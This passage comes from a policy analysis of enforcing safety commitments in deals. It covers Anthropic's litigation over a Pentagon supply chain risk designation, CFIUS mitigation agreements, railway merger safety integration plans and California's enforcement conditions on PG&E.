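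The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because Lin's case involved a narrower definition and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under it. They disagree more directly about Hegseth's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which depends heavily on the order of events. The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and acted only after the talks failed. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which supports Lin's interpretation, but he also complained that the company was claiming "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic announced its refusal publicly, so a judge can't easily separate the Pentagon's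 reaction to the refusal from its reaction to the speech.

Anthropic needs to win both cases, because even if Lin's ruling survives, the other designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

Contractors also face uncertainty about what a designation covers. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department interpreted the designation Lin later set aside fairly narrowly, telling her court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for a military system. The industry association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*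 (2026) argues that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

The ruling also creates an awkward incentive for anyone drafting a safety term. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to change how Claude behaves, which also lets Anthropic enforce its prohibitions without going to court. A developer with only contractual limits might be less likely to be designated, but would find it harder to detect or stop a breach.

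On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had called any error over notice harmless, because Anthropic got a chance to respond later and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more likely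 than usual.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and it published extracts from that agreement. The public knows the terms of Google's classified April 2026 deal only through press reports.

| | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it | Google's agreement, as reported |
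|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses within Anthropic's rules for national security customers | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Models may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon should not use the models without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | The Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance |
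| Who can check | Anthropic, in part through Claude's training | OpenAI, through its own safety filters and staff with security clearances | Apparently only the Pentagon |

OpenAI's weapons clause adds almost nothing to existing rules, because it applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The clause would therefore weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. The surveillance clause, which OpenAI strengthened after public criticism, may go further, because it covers personal data bought from commercial sources, including some that agencies could otherwise use lawfully. But it prohibits only intentional surveillance, and OpenAI would have to learn the purpose of a classified search before it could object.

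Google's reported terms are weaker still. The Pentagon presumably decides what counts as "appropriate" oversight, since Google reportedly has no veto. Even if Google could sue over a breach, it would first have to discover the breach on a classified network. None of the three companies' published or reported terms lets an outside body inspect how the military uses the models, although an inspector with a security clearance could do so without revealing secrets.

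Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which had more elaborate arrangements to protect its mission but did not visibly resist the government. Goldblatt concludes that leaders' conviction mattered more than legal structure. This is plausible, since Anthropic's trustees could advise Amodei or change the board but had no direct power over the contract. But the comparison covers only two companies, and OpenAI's leaders may simply have thought its terms were good enough. OpenAI also had some leverage to ask for more when it negotiated, because a competitor's exclusion had made OpenAI's models more valuable to the Pentagon.

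Anthropic refused to allow uses it considered dangerous. Its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses from other suppliers, and may have made those suppliers less willing to insist on limits of their own. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

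## National security agreements on foreign investment

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling Claude to other customers. A foreign company that wants to buy an American one has less room to refuse, because the federal government can block the purchase or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, uses this threat to negotiate binding mitigation agreements, which let a foreign investment proceed subject to security conditions. Most of the safety commitments described so far depended on a private party's willingness to sue, whereas mitigation agreements come with monitors, fines and a regulator that can stay involved for years.

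### From filing to agreement

Most companies file with the committee voluntarily. Filing is required for certain investments in businesses that work with critical technologies, and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. A company that doesn't have to file may still want to, because the government will not normally review a cleared deal again, a protection called a "safe harbor". The committee can also investigate a deal that nobody reported, even after closing. CFIUS reports that it opened inquiries into 62 such deals in 2025 and asked for a filing in nine cases.

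The parties can submit either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and the committee can add an investigation of up to another 45. If the committee finds a security risk, it can propose conditions. If no conditions would be adequate, or the parties refuse them, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

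A contested case should therefore usually end within 105 days, but companies often restart this period by withdrawing their notice and refiling. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, mostly after the committee had told them that the deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. They refiled 51 of these. In seven other cases, they abandoned the deal because the committee could find no adequate terms or they would not accept the ones it proposed.

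Companies are unlikely to get much help from the courts. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that judges cannot review a president's finding that a deal threatens national security. But in the 2014 *Ralls* case, the D.C. Circuit held that a fair process requires the government to tell a company about its decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Companies can also challenge the terms of an agreement, but according to the article, most challenges will probably fail because the government defines the risk that the terms have to address.

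The safe harbor also gives the committee leverage after closing, because the committee can reopen the case if there is a material breach of the agreement or a material misstatement in the filing. An investor that breaks its promises could therefore lose the company it bought, whereas Google faced no comparable risk if it broke its promises to DeepMind's founders.

### What the agreements require

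Suppose a foreign company buys an American business that stores hospital records. Under terms that CFIUS lists as typical, the agreement could require the business to keep the records in the United States, on a network separate from its new owner's. Only authorised people could see them, and the business would need the government's approval before moving them. A government-approved security officer would work inside the business, and an approved director would sit on its board. The agreement could also restrict communication between the business and its owner, and require annual reports and independent audits.

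The Treasury and at least one other agency now monitor each new agreement. They can inspect premises and records, question staff and speak regularly to the security officer and any outside monitor. Companies may also have to report actual or suspected violations. California's attorney general lacked this kind of reporting clause when he wanted to know how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

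In 2025 the committee dealt with 140 declarations and 207 notices. It adopted mitigation measures for 25 of the notices and cleared 15 of those deals under mitigation agreements. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, having terminated 23 and materially modified four.

The agencies monitored agreements less in 2025, making 40 site visits, down from 79 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years. A six-week government shutdown in the autumn probably explains only a small part of the decline. Wiley Rein, a law firm, counts five civil penalties in 2024. The report for 2025 discloses none, though Pillsbury, another law firm, cautions that this does not prove the committee imposed none.

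The public list of penalties from CFIUS gives a good idea of how these agreements fail.

| Year | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late | $60 million |
| 2024 | The parties did not move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary at closing | $18 million, part of which the committee could waive, and the sale of the foreign buyer's interest in the subsidiary |
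| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving nobody to oversee security | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | A filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents | $1.25 million; the parties abandoned the deal |
| 2023 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
| 2023 | Parties in two cases missed deadlines for selling a business | $200,000 and $100,000 |
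| 2019 | A party did not restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |
| 2018 | A party repeatedly broke its agreement, including by failing to adopt security policies | $1 million |

The case over the loss of directors resembles Magnum's clash with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, except that CFIUS did not need anyone inside the company to sue. It treated the loss as a breach by the company itself, even though the shareholders had arranged it, and imposed a fine.

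For a minor first offence, the committee may send a letter recording the violation instead of imposing a penalty, and it can count the violation against the company later. One recipient had violated an order by transferring assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons, so the committee seems to treat some fairly serious conduct as minor.

### T-Mobile's late reports

T-Mobile US, an American mobile network whose main shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with its rival Sprint. The agreement is not public. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile broke it between August 2020 and June 2021 by failing to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

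According to Total Telecom, T-Mobile said that technical problems while it was combining its systems with Sprint's had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. The company said the information went to the wrong law enforcement agency but never left the law enforcement community, and that no hacker was involved. CFIUS nevertheless concluded that the violations had harmed national security. Both accounts could be accurate, because a request to a phone company can reveal whom investigators are watching, and even another agency may have no right to know that.

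The committee announced T-Mobile's $60 million penalty in August 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024) notes that the committee had never before named a company it had penalised. It could name T-Mobile because the company had already disclosed the agreement. Hunton, a law firm, called the fine by far the largest the committee had disclosed, and it still makes up about two-thirds of the total penalties on the committee's public list.

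The fine was small for T-Mobile, which has annual revenue of about $80 billion, and it came more than three years after the last violation. Such a delay matters more for an AI developer, which might release several new models during the case, than for a company that has to protect the same kind of data for decades. The reporting duty was the stronger part of the arrangement, because failing to report was itself a breach. T-Mobile has since worked with the committee to improve its compliance, and it does not appear in any later case on the public list.

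### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023 for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union objected, and so did President Biden and both candidates in the 2024 presidential election. CFIUS found a security risk but could not agree on how to deal with it, so it referred the deal to Biden, who blocked it in January 2025. His order allowed later presidents to revisit the decision. That April President Trump asked for a new review, and in June he approved the purchase.

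Nippon paid for the approval with a national security agreement and a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over named decisions. Manufacturing Dive reports that it committed to investing $11 billion in the United States by 2028 and that American citizens would make up a majority of US Steel's board. According to the companies' announcement, as Weil, a law firm, quotes it, the government can appoint one independent director, and US Steel needs the consent of the president or his designee for:

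- reductions in the promised investment;
- a change to its name or headquarters;
- a move of its legal home outside the United States;
- transfers of production or jobs abroad;
- material purchases of competing American businesses;
- certain decisions on closing or idling its American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

Fortune (2025) reported that the companies did not publish the agreement. But the golden share is part of US Steel's public certificate of incorporation, so outsiders know more about it than about most mitigation agreements. The share has no expiry date, and S&P Global found that the certificate gives the consent rights to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and the Commerce Department at other times.

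The first dispute came within three months. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where about 800 people worked. *Granite City Works must remain open* (Ritenbaugh, 2025) had reported that the deal prohibited Nippon from closing or selling the plant for two years without Trump's approval. US Steel reversed its decision after the administration intervened. It told The Japan Times (2025) that it had wanted "to maintain flexibility" and was pleased to have found a solution.

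The *Harvard Law Review* article treats this as the first use of the veto, but the White House statement quoted in Transport Topics refers only to "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority." If that is accurate, the government got its way without a formal refusal, and nobody had to decide whether ending slab processing counted as closing or idling a plant. US Steel had a reason not to contest the point, since it will need the same official's consent for other decisions while the share exists.

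In a letter to the company that November, Trump (2025) then named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. A named official with time to follow the company is probably a better monitor than a president, but both men hold these roles only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them at any time.

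The golden share also affected US Steel's talks with its union in 2026. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) that the share gave the union some job protections it would normally have to negotiate for. But it did not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, one of the union's main fears about Nippon. Velazquez called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by supporting unions.

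In November the United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel reached a tentative contract for more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It includes $4.5 billion of investment in plants where the union represents the workers. The union said this would pay for "significant safety improvements", according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). Neither accidents nor pollution appears in the companies' list of consent rights, so the workers had to bargain for safety themselves.

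### Microsoft's assurances about G42

CFIUS could not review Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, because the money was leaving the United States. The government had leverage through export licensing instead, because G42 wanted advanced American chips and since 2023 exporters had needed a Commerce Department licence to send them to the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried that G42's links with Chinese companies could give China access to the technology.

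Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 had already been cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances in a binding agreement, which Microsoft later called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft said the agreement committed both companies to developing and deploying AI securely and responsibly, with rules on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers.

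The security rules are much easier to enforce than the promise about responsible AI. An inspector can find out whether a data centre contains a banned supplier's equipment or whether G42 checked a customer's identity. "Responsible" deployment could mean anything from a published policy to a ban on particular uses, and the companies have not released the text that would settle its meaning.

It is also unclear what either government could do about a breach of the agreement. In May 2024 Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration would avoid relying on Emirati courts, but it leaves enforcement to a company that owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services. Microsoft would have good reason to act if G42 leaked Microsoft's technology, but less reason if G42 used AI to harm people without hurting Microsoft.

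The chip licences partly make up for this. Unlike an investor that has already paid, the government regains leverage whenever the customer wants more or better chips, because it can refuse the next licence. In November 2025 Microsoft said that the Biden administration had allowed it to ship the equivalent of 21,500 of NVIDIA's A100 chips to the Emirates, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 newer NVIDIA chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The government would still struggle to recover chips already in Abu Dhabi, and it may not want to refuse a licence if it is also trying to promote American exports.

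### Could this work for AI safety?

Several parts of the CFIUS system would fill gaps in California's memorandum with OpenAI. A version of the memorandum modelled on a CFIUS mitigation agreement could place an approved safety officer inside the company, who would have access to test results and have to report failures to the regulator. It could also require the company to replace an independent director within a set time, and treat a vacancy as a breach.

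CFIUS could not simply impose such terms on AI developers under its present powers. The law lets it address a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If a Japanese investor wanted a tenth of an American AI developer and a seat on its board, the committee could ask whether the investor might obtain the developer's secrets. It could not easily demand better testing of the developer's models, because a badly tested model would be just as dangerous without the Japanese investment. An investment by an American company would not come before the committee at all. Competition authorities can review a domestic deal, but they examine its effects on the market. Some safety regulators attach conditions to deals, but they oversee industries such as railways.

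Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 goes further by covering British buyers as well as foreign ones. It requires buyers to notify the government of many acquisitions in sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can block a deal or impose conditions, and must publish a notice of each final order, but they too can act only on national security grounds.

Secrecy is another obstacle. American law requires CFIUS to keep the companies' information confidential, including the fact that they filed, unless an exception applies. This confidentiality is reasonable when an agreement describes the weak points of a military supplier. For AI, the public would need to know at least what a developer had promised and whether it had complied, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to notice if a regulator stopped making visits or imposing fines. An AI agreement could publish its main terms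 and keep the technical details of dangerous capabilities in a confidential annex.

Long-term monitoring has also lost political support. In its investment policy of February 2025, which A&O Shearman quotes, the Trump administration preferred "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" to permanent obligations. The policy has had little visible effect so far, since the committee ended slightly fewer agreements in 2025 than in 2024. It would suit a one-off task such as removing a supplier's equipment, but an AI developer could not complete its safety testing obligations, because every new model can bring new risks. The administration did accept a permanent arrangement with US Steel, which suggests that it objects more to ongoing paperwork than to lasting control.

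*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that a golden share is more flexible than an ordinary mitigation agreement, because the company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto in a particular case. This flexibility would be useful in AI, where nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. But it would also let officials approve an unsafe release for economic or military reasons, or use the veto to extract concessions unrelated to safety. The government used its leverage to keep U.S. Steel's Granite City plant running, and the company had little choice but to describe this as a solution.

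The government also buys from AI developers, and it has sometimes wanted fewer restrictions than they did. A standard term in mitigation agreements is an assurance that the company will keep supplying the government for a defined period. In an agreement with Anthropic, that term could have prevented the company from withdrawing Claude over autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anyone adapting these agreements for AI would need to omit the term, or at least let a developer suspend a model if it had good evidence that the model was unsafe.

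## Safety conditions on railway mergers and a utility's bankruptcy

Regulators of railways and electricity companies have wider powers over safety than the Committee on Foreign Investment. They oversee a company before and after a deal, and when it needs their approval they can ask how it will prevent accidents. Since 2002, large American railways that merge their operations have had to write a safety plan and follow it or face fines. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is an electricity and gas company whose equipment had started deadly wildfires. In 2020 California let it leave bankruptcy on condition that it accept an enforcement process through which it can lose its licence.

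### What went wrong at Union Pacific

Union Pacific took over a struggling rival, Southern Pacific, in 1996. By the following autumn its trains were stuck across Texas and much of the West. High Country News describes a carload of rice that a Texas company sent from Missouri to Tennessee. Before the merger the trip took less than a week, but a month after this shipment left, the car was on a siding in Utah. The chairman of the Texas Railroad Commission estimated that poor service had cost the state's businesses $400 million in three months.

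The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Assurance and Compliance Program Report* reports five major collisions between 22 June and 31 August 1997, which killed five employees and two trespassers. Accidents in railway yards killed four more employees. Two freight trains collided head-on at Devine, Texas. At Fort Worth, four unoccupied locomotives hit a departing freight train at about 60 miles an hour, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

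The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, sent as many as 80 federal and state inspectors to Union Pacific for two weeks in August and September. It sent another 87 for a week in November, after two more collisions, and put one of its own managers in the company's operations centre.

| What the inspectors found | What Union Pacific did or promised |
|---|---|
| Senior managers praised safety, but field managers put efficiency first | The chief safety officer would report directly to the president |
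| Too few train crews | It hired 3,800 people in 1997, including 800 for train crews, and planned to hire at least 4,300 in 1998 |
| Tired crews with unpredictable shifts | Crews could take a day off after seven days of work in a row |
| Overworked and poorly trained dispatchers | It hired 33 dispatchers and lightened the load of 11 positions |
| Defects on a high percentage of locomotives | It would set up quality control for inspections and repairs |
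| Many complaints that managers harassed staff who delayed trains for safety reasons | It announced that no employee had to perform an unsafe act |

The FRA judged that the different cultures of the two merged railways "played a key role" in how Union Pacific approached safety. But some of the problems could have arisen without a merger. The agency attributed the shortage of crews partly to rising traffic, unexpected vacancies and long training times. In its last report to regulators on the merger, Union Pacific said that before the merger Southern Pacific had been providing the worst rail service in the country and was close to a financial crisis. Union Pacific had an interest in saying so, but even if it was right, a buyer that knows it is taking over a failing railway has more reason to plan for trouble.

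The FRA's own methods may have contributed too. GAO's *Rail Transportation* (1997), an audit by Congress's investigative office, found that the agency's inspectors were visiting fewer sites because of its new policy of working in partnership with large railways. It also found that preliminary safety figures for 1996 had improved, so the policy had not obviously failed before the collisions.

### Who writes the plan and who enforces it

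Regulators concluded that Union Pacific had planned too little for safety before it combined the two networks. The FRA and the Surface Transportation Board, which decides whether railways may merge, therefore adopted joint rules in 2002. The Board's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) explains the reasoning. In a safety integration plan, the merging railways explain how they will carry out each step safely. The rules require a plan when two of the largest railways merge, or when one of the largest combines operations with a medium-sized railway.

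The railways write the plan themselves and must file it within 60 days of applying to merge. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it has to cover 12 subjects:

- corporate culture;
- training;
- operating practices, including rest hours and drug testing;
- locomotives and other equipment;
- signals and train control;
- track and bridges;
- hazardous materials;
- dispatching;
- road crossings;
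- staffing;
- capital investment;
- the compatibility of information systems.

For each one, the railways must describe how they differ, what they will do step by step, how much money and staff they will use, and when they will finish. For staffing, for instance, they must give the current and proposed number of employees in each type of job the merger will affect. This requirement would have forced Union Pacific to show in 1996 whether it had enough dispatchers.

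The FRA approves a plan if the plan gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction." The Board decides whether to approve the merger after considering competition, the environment and the public interest, and the FRA cannot veto the merger. If the Board approves the merger and adopts the plan, it makes compliance a condition of its approval. The merged railway must then run the affected lines under an FRA-approved plan.

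Some railways objected to this arrangement. Their trade association argued that only the Board could lawfully approve a plan. Guilford, a smaller railway company, argued that the rules were unnecessary because merging railways already know that accidents cost money. Union Pacific's experience is good evidence against Guilford's argument, because the company had strong financial reasons to avoid the breakdown and still had to cut its dividend in February 1998. CNN Money's *UP hauling tons of trouble* (1998) reports that the cut would save $230 million a year for yards and track. Union Pacific's managers seem to have misjudged the risk, and a regulator who reads the plan in advance could catch such a mistake.

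A plan is much easier to enforce than most of the private promises in earlier deals. The FRA can fine a railway for each violation and count each day it continues as a separate offence, though it can fine individuals only for wilful violations. It doesn't have to prove that it suffered a loss or was a party to a contract. It can also use its other powers under railway safety law.

The rules are less strict for amendments. A railway can propose one at any time, and it takes effect after 30 days unless the FRA has rejected it. An understaffed agency could let a weak amendment take effect by not acting in time.

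The plan binds the railway until it has fully integrated the two networks. The FRA reports to the Board on progress for up to five years, or less if the Board's oversight or the integration ends sooner. California's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, has no expiry date. A time limit makes sense for railways because the plan deals with the dangers of combining two networks, and ordinary safety law still applies afterwards. It would be a poor model for an industry with little ordinary safety law.

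### The division of Conrail

Regulators tried out these plans before they wrote the rules. In the late 1990s, CSX and Norfolk Southern bought Conrail, a large railway in the Northeast, and divided it between them. Progressive Railroading's *STB, FRA team up to tame merging-railroad integration* (2002) reports that, at the request of the FRA and labour unions, the Board required both buyers to file safety integration plans.

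Both chief executives later testified to the Board that they had run into operational and safety difficulties, even though they had prepared plans and could learn from earlier mergers. An analyst quoted in Trains' *CPKC system cutover triggers service woes in some former KCS locations* still counts the 1999 integration among the industry's "renowned debacles" in switching computer systems.

The executives' testimony is credible because it didn't make them look good. It shows that a plan can't guarantee a smooth merger, though the difficulties might have been worse without the plans. The regulators took the testimony as more evidence that large mergers are dangerous enough to need a plan. A sceptic could fairly reply that the regulators were making a measure compulsory after its first big test had gone badly. Settling the argument would require comparing accident rates on the divided Conrail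 lines with those on similar lines that hadn't changed hands.

### Canadian Pacific and Kansas City Southern

Canadian Pacific's purchase of Kansas City Southern in 2023 was an easier test because the two networks met only in Kansas City, which left little overlapping track to reorganise. The new railway, CPKC, runs through Canada, the United States and Mexico. The Surface Transportation Board required CPKC to follow a safety integration plan under the FRA's supervision (*STB Approves CP/KCS Merger With Conditions and Extended Oversight Period*, 2023). The Board also imposed seven years of its own oversight, its longest ever, to cover three years of integration and the four years afterwards.

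A good safety record at CPKC would be weak evidence that the plan worked, because Canadian Pacific was already unusually safe. Trains' *Regulators approve Canadian Pacific-Kansas City Southern merger* reports that Canadian Pacific's train accident rate in 2022 was 69% below the average for the largest American railways. The Board also expected the merger to improve safety by moving about 64,000 truckloads a year from roads to rail, a benefit that would not depend on the plan.

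The most difficult moment so far came on 3 May 2025, when CPKC replaced Kansas City Southern's computer system in the United States. CPKC had prepared for more than two years, but the new system needed more precise data than the old one, and some of the tracks where customers stored cars were missing from the data or badly mapped. Staff lost track of cars, so the computers couldn't produce instructions for the crews who collected and delivered them. Yards filled up, which made cars even harder to find.

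A separate condition then forced the company to respond in public. CPKC had promised to find the cause and publish a plan within two weeks if certain measures of service fell below fixed levels over four weeks. CPKC (2025) reported that it had completed 72.6% of local pick-ups and deliveries in the four weeks to 6 June, below the trigger of 76%. On-time performance for mixed freight fell to 57.3% a week later, below the trigger of 58.3%. The company published its plan on 20 June, three days after the Board's chairman had asked for one. On the old Canadian Pacific lines, where the computers hadn't changed, local service stayed above 94%.

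These figures measure late deliveries and don't show that CPKC became less safe, but they do show how useful a numerical trigger can be. Nobody had to argue about whether service was bad enough for the company's duty to begin, whereas people can argue at length about whether a plan gives "reasonable assurance". A numerical trigger for safety would be harder to design, because serious accidents are rare and their number can jump by chance. Regulators could instead count more frequent events, such as trains running past stop signals, failed equipment inspections or crews working beyond their legal hours.

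The FRA has also used its general powers over CPKC. In a December 2025 letter, its administrator, Fink (2025), required the railway's crews from Mexico to stay within 10 miles of the border crossing when they enter the United States. He understood that they already did, so the limit mainly prevents CPKC from extending their routes later.

### Union Pacific tries again

Union Pacific now wants to buy Norfolk Southern and create a railway of more than 50,000 miles. On 30 April 2026, the two companies filed a revised application with a new version of their safety plan, the *Safety Integration Plan* (2026). In the plan, which runs to more than 160 pages, they expect to combine their operations over three years and foresee no harm to safety. Their networks mostly meet end to end, like those that formed CPKC.

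In many areas the companies intend to keep their separate safety programmes until they have finished a full review and a detailed plan for combining them. This caution is sensible, since Union Pacific's last big merger suffered from too little preparation. But the FRA therefore has to judge some of the most important steps before the companies have worked them out. An appendix lists the main tasks with estimated dates and resources, and the agency can ask for more information before it approves anything.

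Regulators have particular reason to examine the chapter on corporate culture. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Norfolk Southern got safer after Ohio crash* (2025) reports that in 2024 federal regulators cancelled a review of Union Pacific's safety culture, alleging that the company had coached employees and threatened them with discipline. Inspectors had heard complaints of intimidation at the same railway in 1997. The allegation suggests that regulators can't rely on managers' descriptions of their own culture and need to hear from staff who can speak without risk.

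The Board has not decided on the merger. It found the first application incomplete in January 2026, accepted a revised one in May, and restarted the case in August after the companies supplied more information. In September it refused to dismiss the application (Union Pacific, 2026). The companies also announced a jobs-for-life agreement with a union, SMART-MD. The agreement could help with staffing if it keeps experienced workers on the railway. By 20 November the first round of comments had produced more than 130 filings (Mathews, 2026, *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments*).

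The Transportation Department, which includes the FRA, had until 3 December to submit preliminary comments. Franz (2026) expects a ruling no earlier than late summer 2027, after the Board has finished its environmental review. That review is supposed to include the FRA's findings on the safety plan.

If the merger goes ahead, a fall in accidents will not by itself show that the plan worked, because both railways reported safety improvements before merging. Norfolk Southern cut its reportable train accidents by nearly 30% in 2025, and Union Pacific's chief safety officer said his company had halved serious injuries, according to Union Pacific (2026). Norfolk Southern had changed its training and bought more trackside detectors after one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and released toxic chemicals. A fair assessment would compare the merged railway with others over the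 same years.

### California's conditions for PG&E

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because it faced billions of dollars in claims from fires its equipment had caused in 2017 and 2018. The worst, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company, could reject any reorganization plan that failed to protect the public interest, according to Greentech Media's *California's Plan for PG&E to Exit Bankruptcy Include Safety Safeguards, Possible Takeover*.

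A deadline increased the commission's leverage, because PG&E needed its plan confirmed by 30 June 2020 to join a new state fund that would help utilities pay for future wildfires. The deadline also put pressure on the commission. Rejecting the plan would make victims of the earlier fires wait longer for compensation, and might leave the state with a bankrupt electricity company in the middle of a fire season. The commission approved the plan with conditions on 28 May, and PG&E left bankruptcy on 1 July.

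Some conditions covered PG&E's leadership and executive pay. The California Public Utilities Commission required the company to change its board, management and governance structure and to divide its territory into local operating regions, according to *CPUC Approves PG&E's Reorganization Plan, Requiring Governance and Oversight Changes* (2020) and the commission's earlier proposal. PG&E replaced most of its directors that summer. Executives would normally lose a material part of their incentive pay if PG&E's equipment started a catastrophic fire, unless the commission decided that this was inappropriate given the company's conduct. The pay rule gives executives a financial reason to prevent fires, though people could disagree about how large a loss counts as "material".

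Independent monitoring took longer to arrange. A federal court already had a monitor inside PG&E because the company was on criminal probation over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno. That probation ended in January 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Bankruptcy* says the commission settled the duties of its own independent safety monitor in August 2021 and released the monitor's first report in October 2022, more than two years after the bankruptcy.

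### Six steps towards losing a licence

The most unusual condition was a ladder of penalties that the commission could climb if PG&E failed to improve. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out six steps, each with its own triggering events:

1. PG&E writes a corrective plan and reports on its progress.
2. The commission oversees the company's management and operations more closely.
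3. An independent monitor examines its work.
4. A chief restructuring officer takes charge of the necessary changes.
5. A receiver runs the company.
6. The commission reviews PG&E's licence and may revoke it.

Some of the triggers depend on safety measurements, and PG&E can leave the process by meeting specific criteria. The steps add to the commission's existing powers.

A regulator that can only revoke a licence will rarely do it, because millions of people would still need electricity the next morning. PG&E would know this and could discount the threat. The ladder solves this problem by starting with steps mild enough for the commission to use, each of which makes the next more believable. California also passed a law in 2020 under which a new nonprofit could take over the company, so revocation would not have to mean blackouts. The last steps would still be slow, expensive and open to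 challenge in court.

The commission used the first step within a year. In November 2020 its president, Marybel Batjer, warned PG&E about defects in how it cleared vegetation near its power lines. According to Utility Dive (2020), state inspectors had found a defect rate "notably higher than those observed for the other utilities." On 15 April 2021 the commission voted unanimously to put the company on step one because it had not concentrated its work where fires were most likely. Courthouse News reports that PG&E had until 5 May to submit a corrective plan and then had to report every 90 days.

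After the vote, PG&E replied that it had cleared vegetation along more than 4,300 miles of line in high-risk districts in 2019 and 2020, and would clear at least another 1,800 miles in 2021. But the commission found that less than 5% of the 2020 work was on the 20 lines PG&E had ranked as most dangerous. A target in miles rewards a company for clearing the easiest routes, so a good safety term has to specify which miles count toward the target.

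Some critics thought the commission was still too lenient. Its own Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, wanted it to reject PG&E's whole 2021 wildfire plan. When the commission voted on step one, it also dropped a proposal to ratify the safety certification PG&E had received in January, and left an earlier certification in force. According to Utility Dive, customers' advocates protested that without a vote they had nothing to appeal in court.

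### Did PG&E become safer?

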